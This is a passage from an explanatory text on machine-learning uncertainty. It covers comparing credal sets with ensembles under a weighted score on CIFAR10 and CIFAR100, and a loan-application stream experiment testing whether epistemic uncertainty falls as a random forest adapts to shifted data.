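The framework can't show whether credal sets are better than ensembles in general, because it turns the ensemble into a credal set before scoring it. The informative comparison is between the same ensemble treated as a set and as an average. The set scores better when the weight λ is below 0.43 on CIFAR10 and 0.33 on CIFAR100, and the average scores better above those values. Manchingal and colleagues recommend a low λ when a system may abstain, as in sorting photographs of diseased crops, and a high λ when it must act, as in driving. The choice between a set and an average therefore depends on the user's needs as well as the score.

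### Whether the uncertainty falls when data arrive

None of these tests directly measures whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh published a benchmark for this in 2024, and de Jong and colleagues did related work. According to Hofman and colleagues, benchmarks before 2026 each used a single representation of uncertainty, so they could not compare credal sets with collections of distributions.

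Hofman and colleagues tested the separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by showing a classifier unfamiliar data and then letting it learn. The classifier was a forest of ten decision trees that updated after each application in a stream of synthetic loan applications. The first 2,000 applicants were at least 40 years old and earned $75,000 or more. All later applicants were younger and earned less, but the rule for approving loans stayed the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose briefly at the change and fell as the forest learned about the new group, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed higher. When the change was gradual, epistemic uncertainty hardly moved.

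An ordinary detection benchmark checks only whether the score rises. Whether it later falls matters just as much, because a score that stayed high after thousands of examples would be measuring how unusual the applicants are rather than how much the forest has left to learn. The demonstration used one kind of classifier and didn't compare credal sets with ensembles, but the same procedure would work for both.
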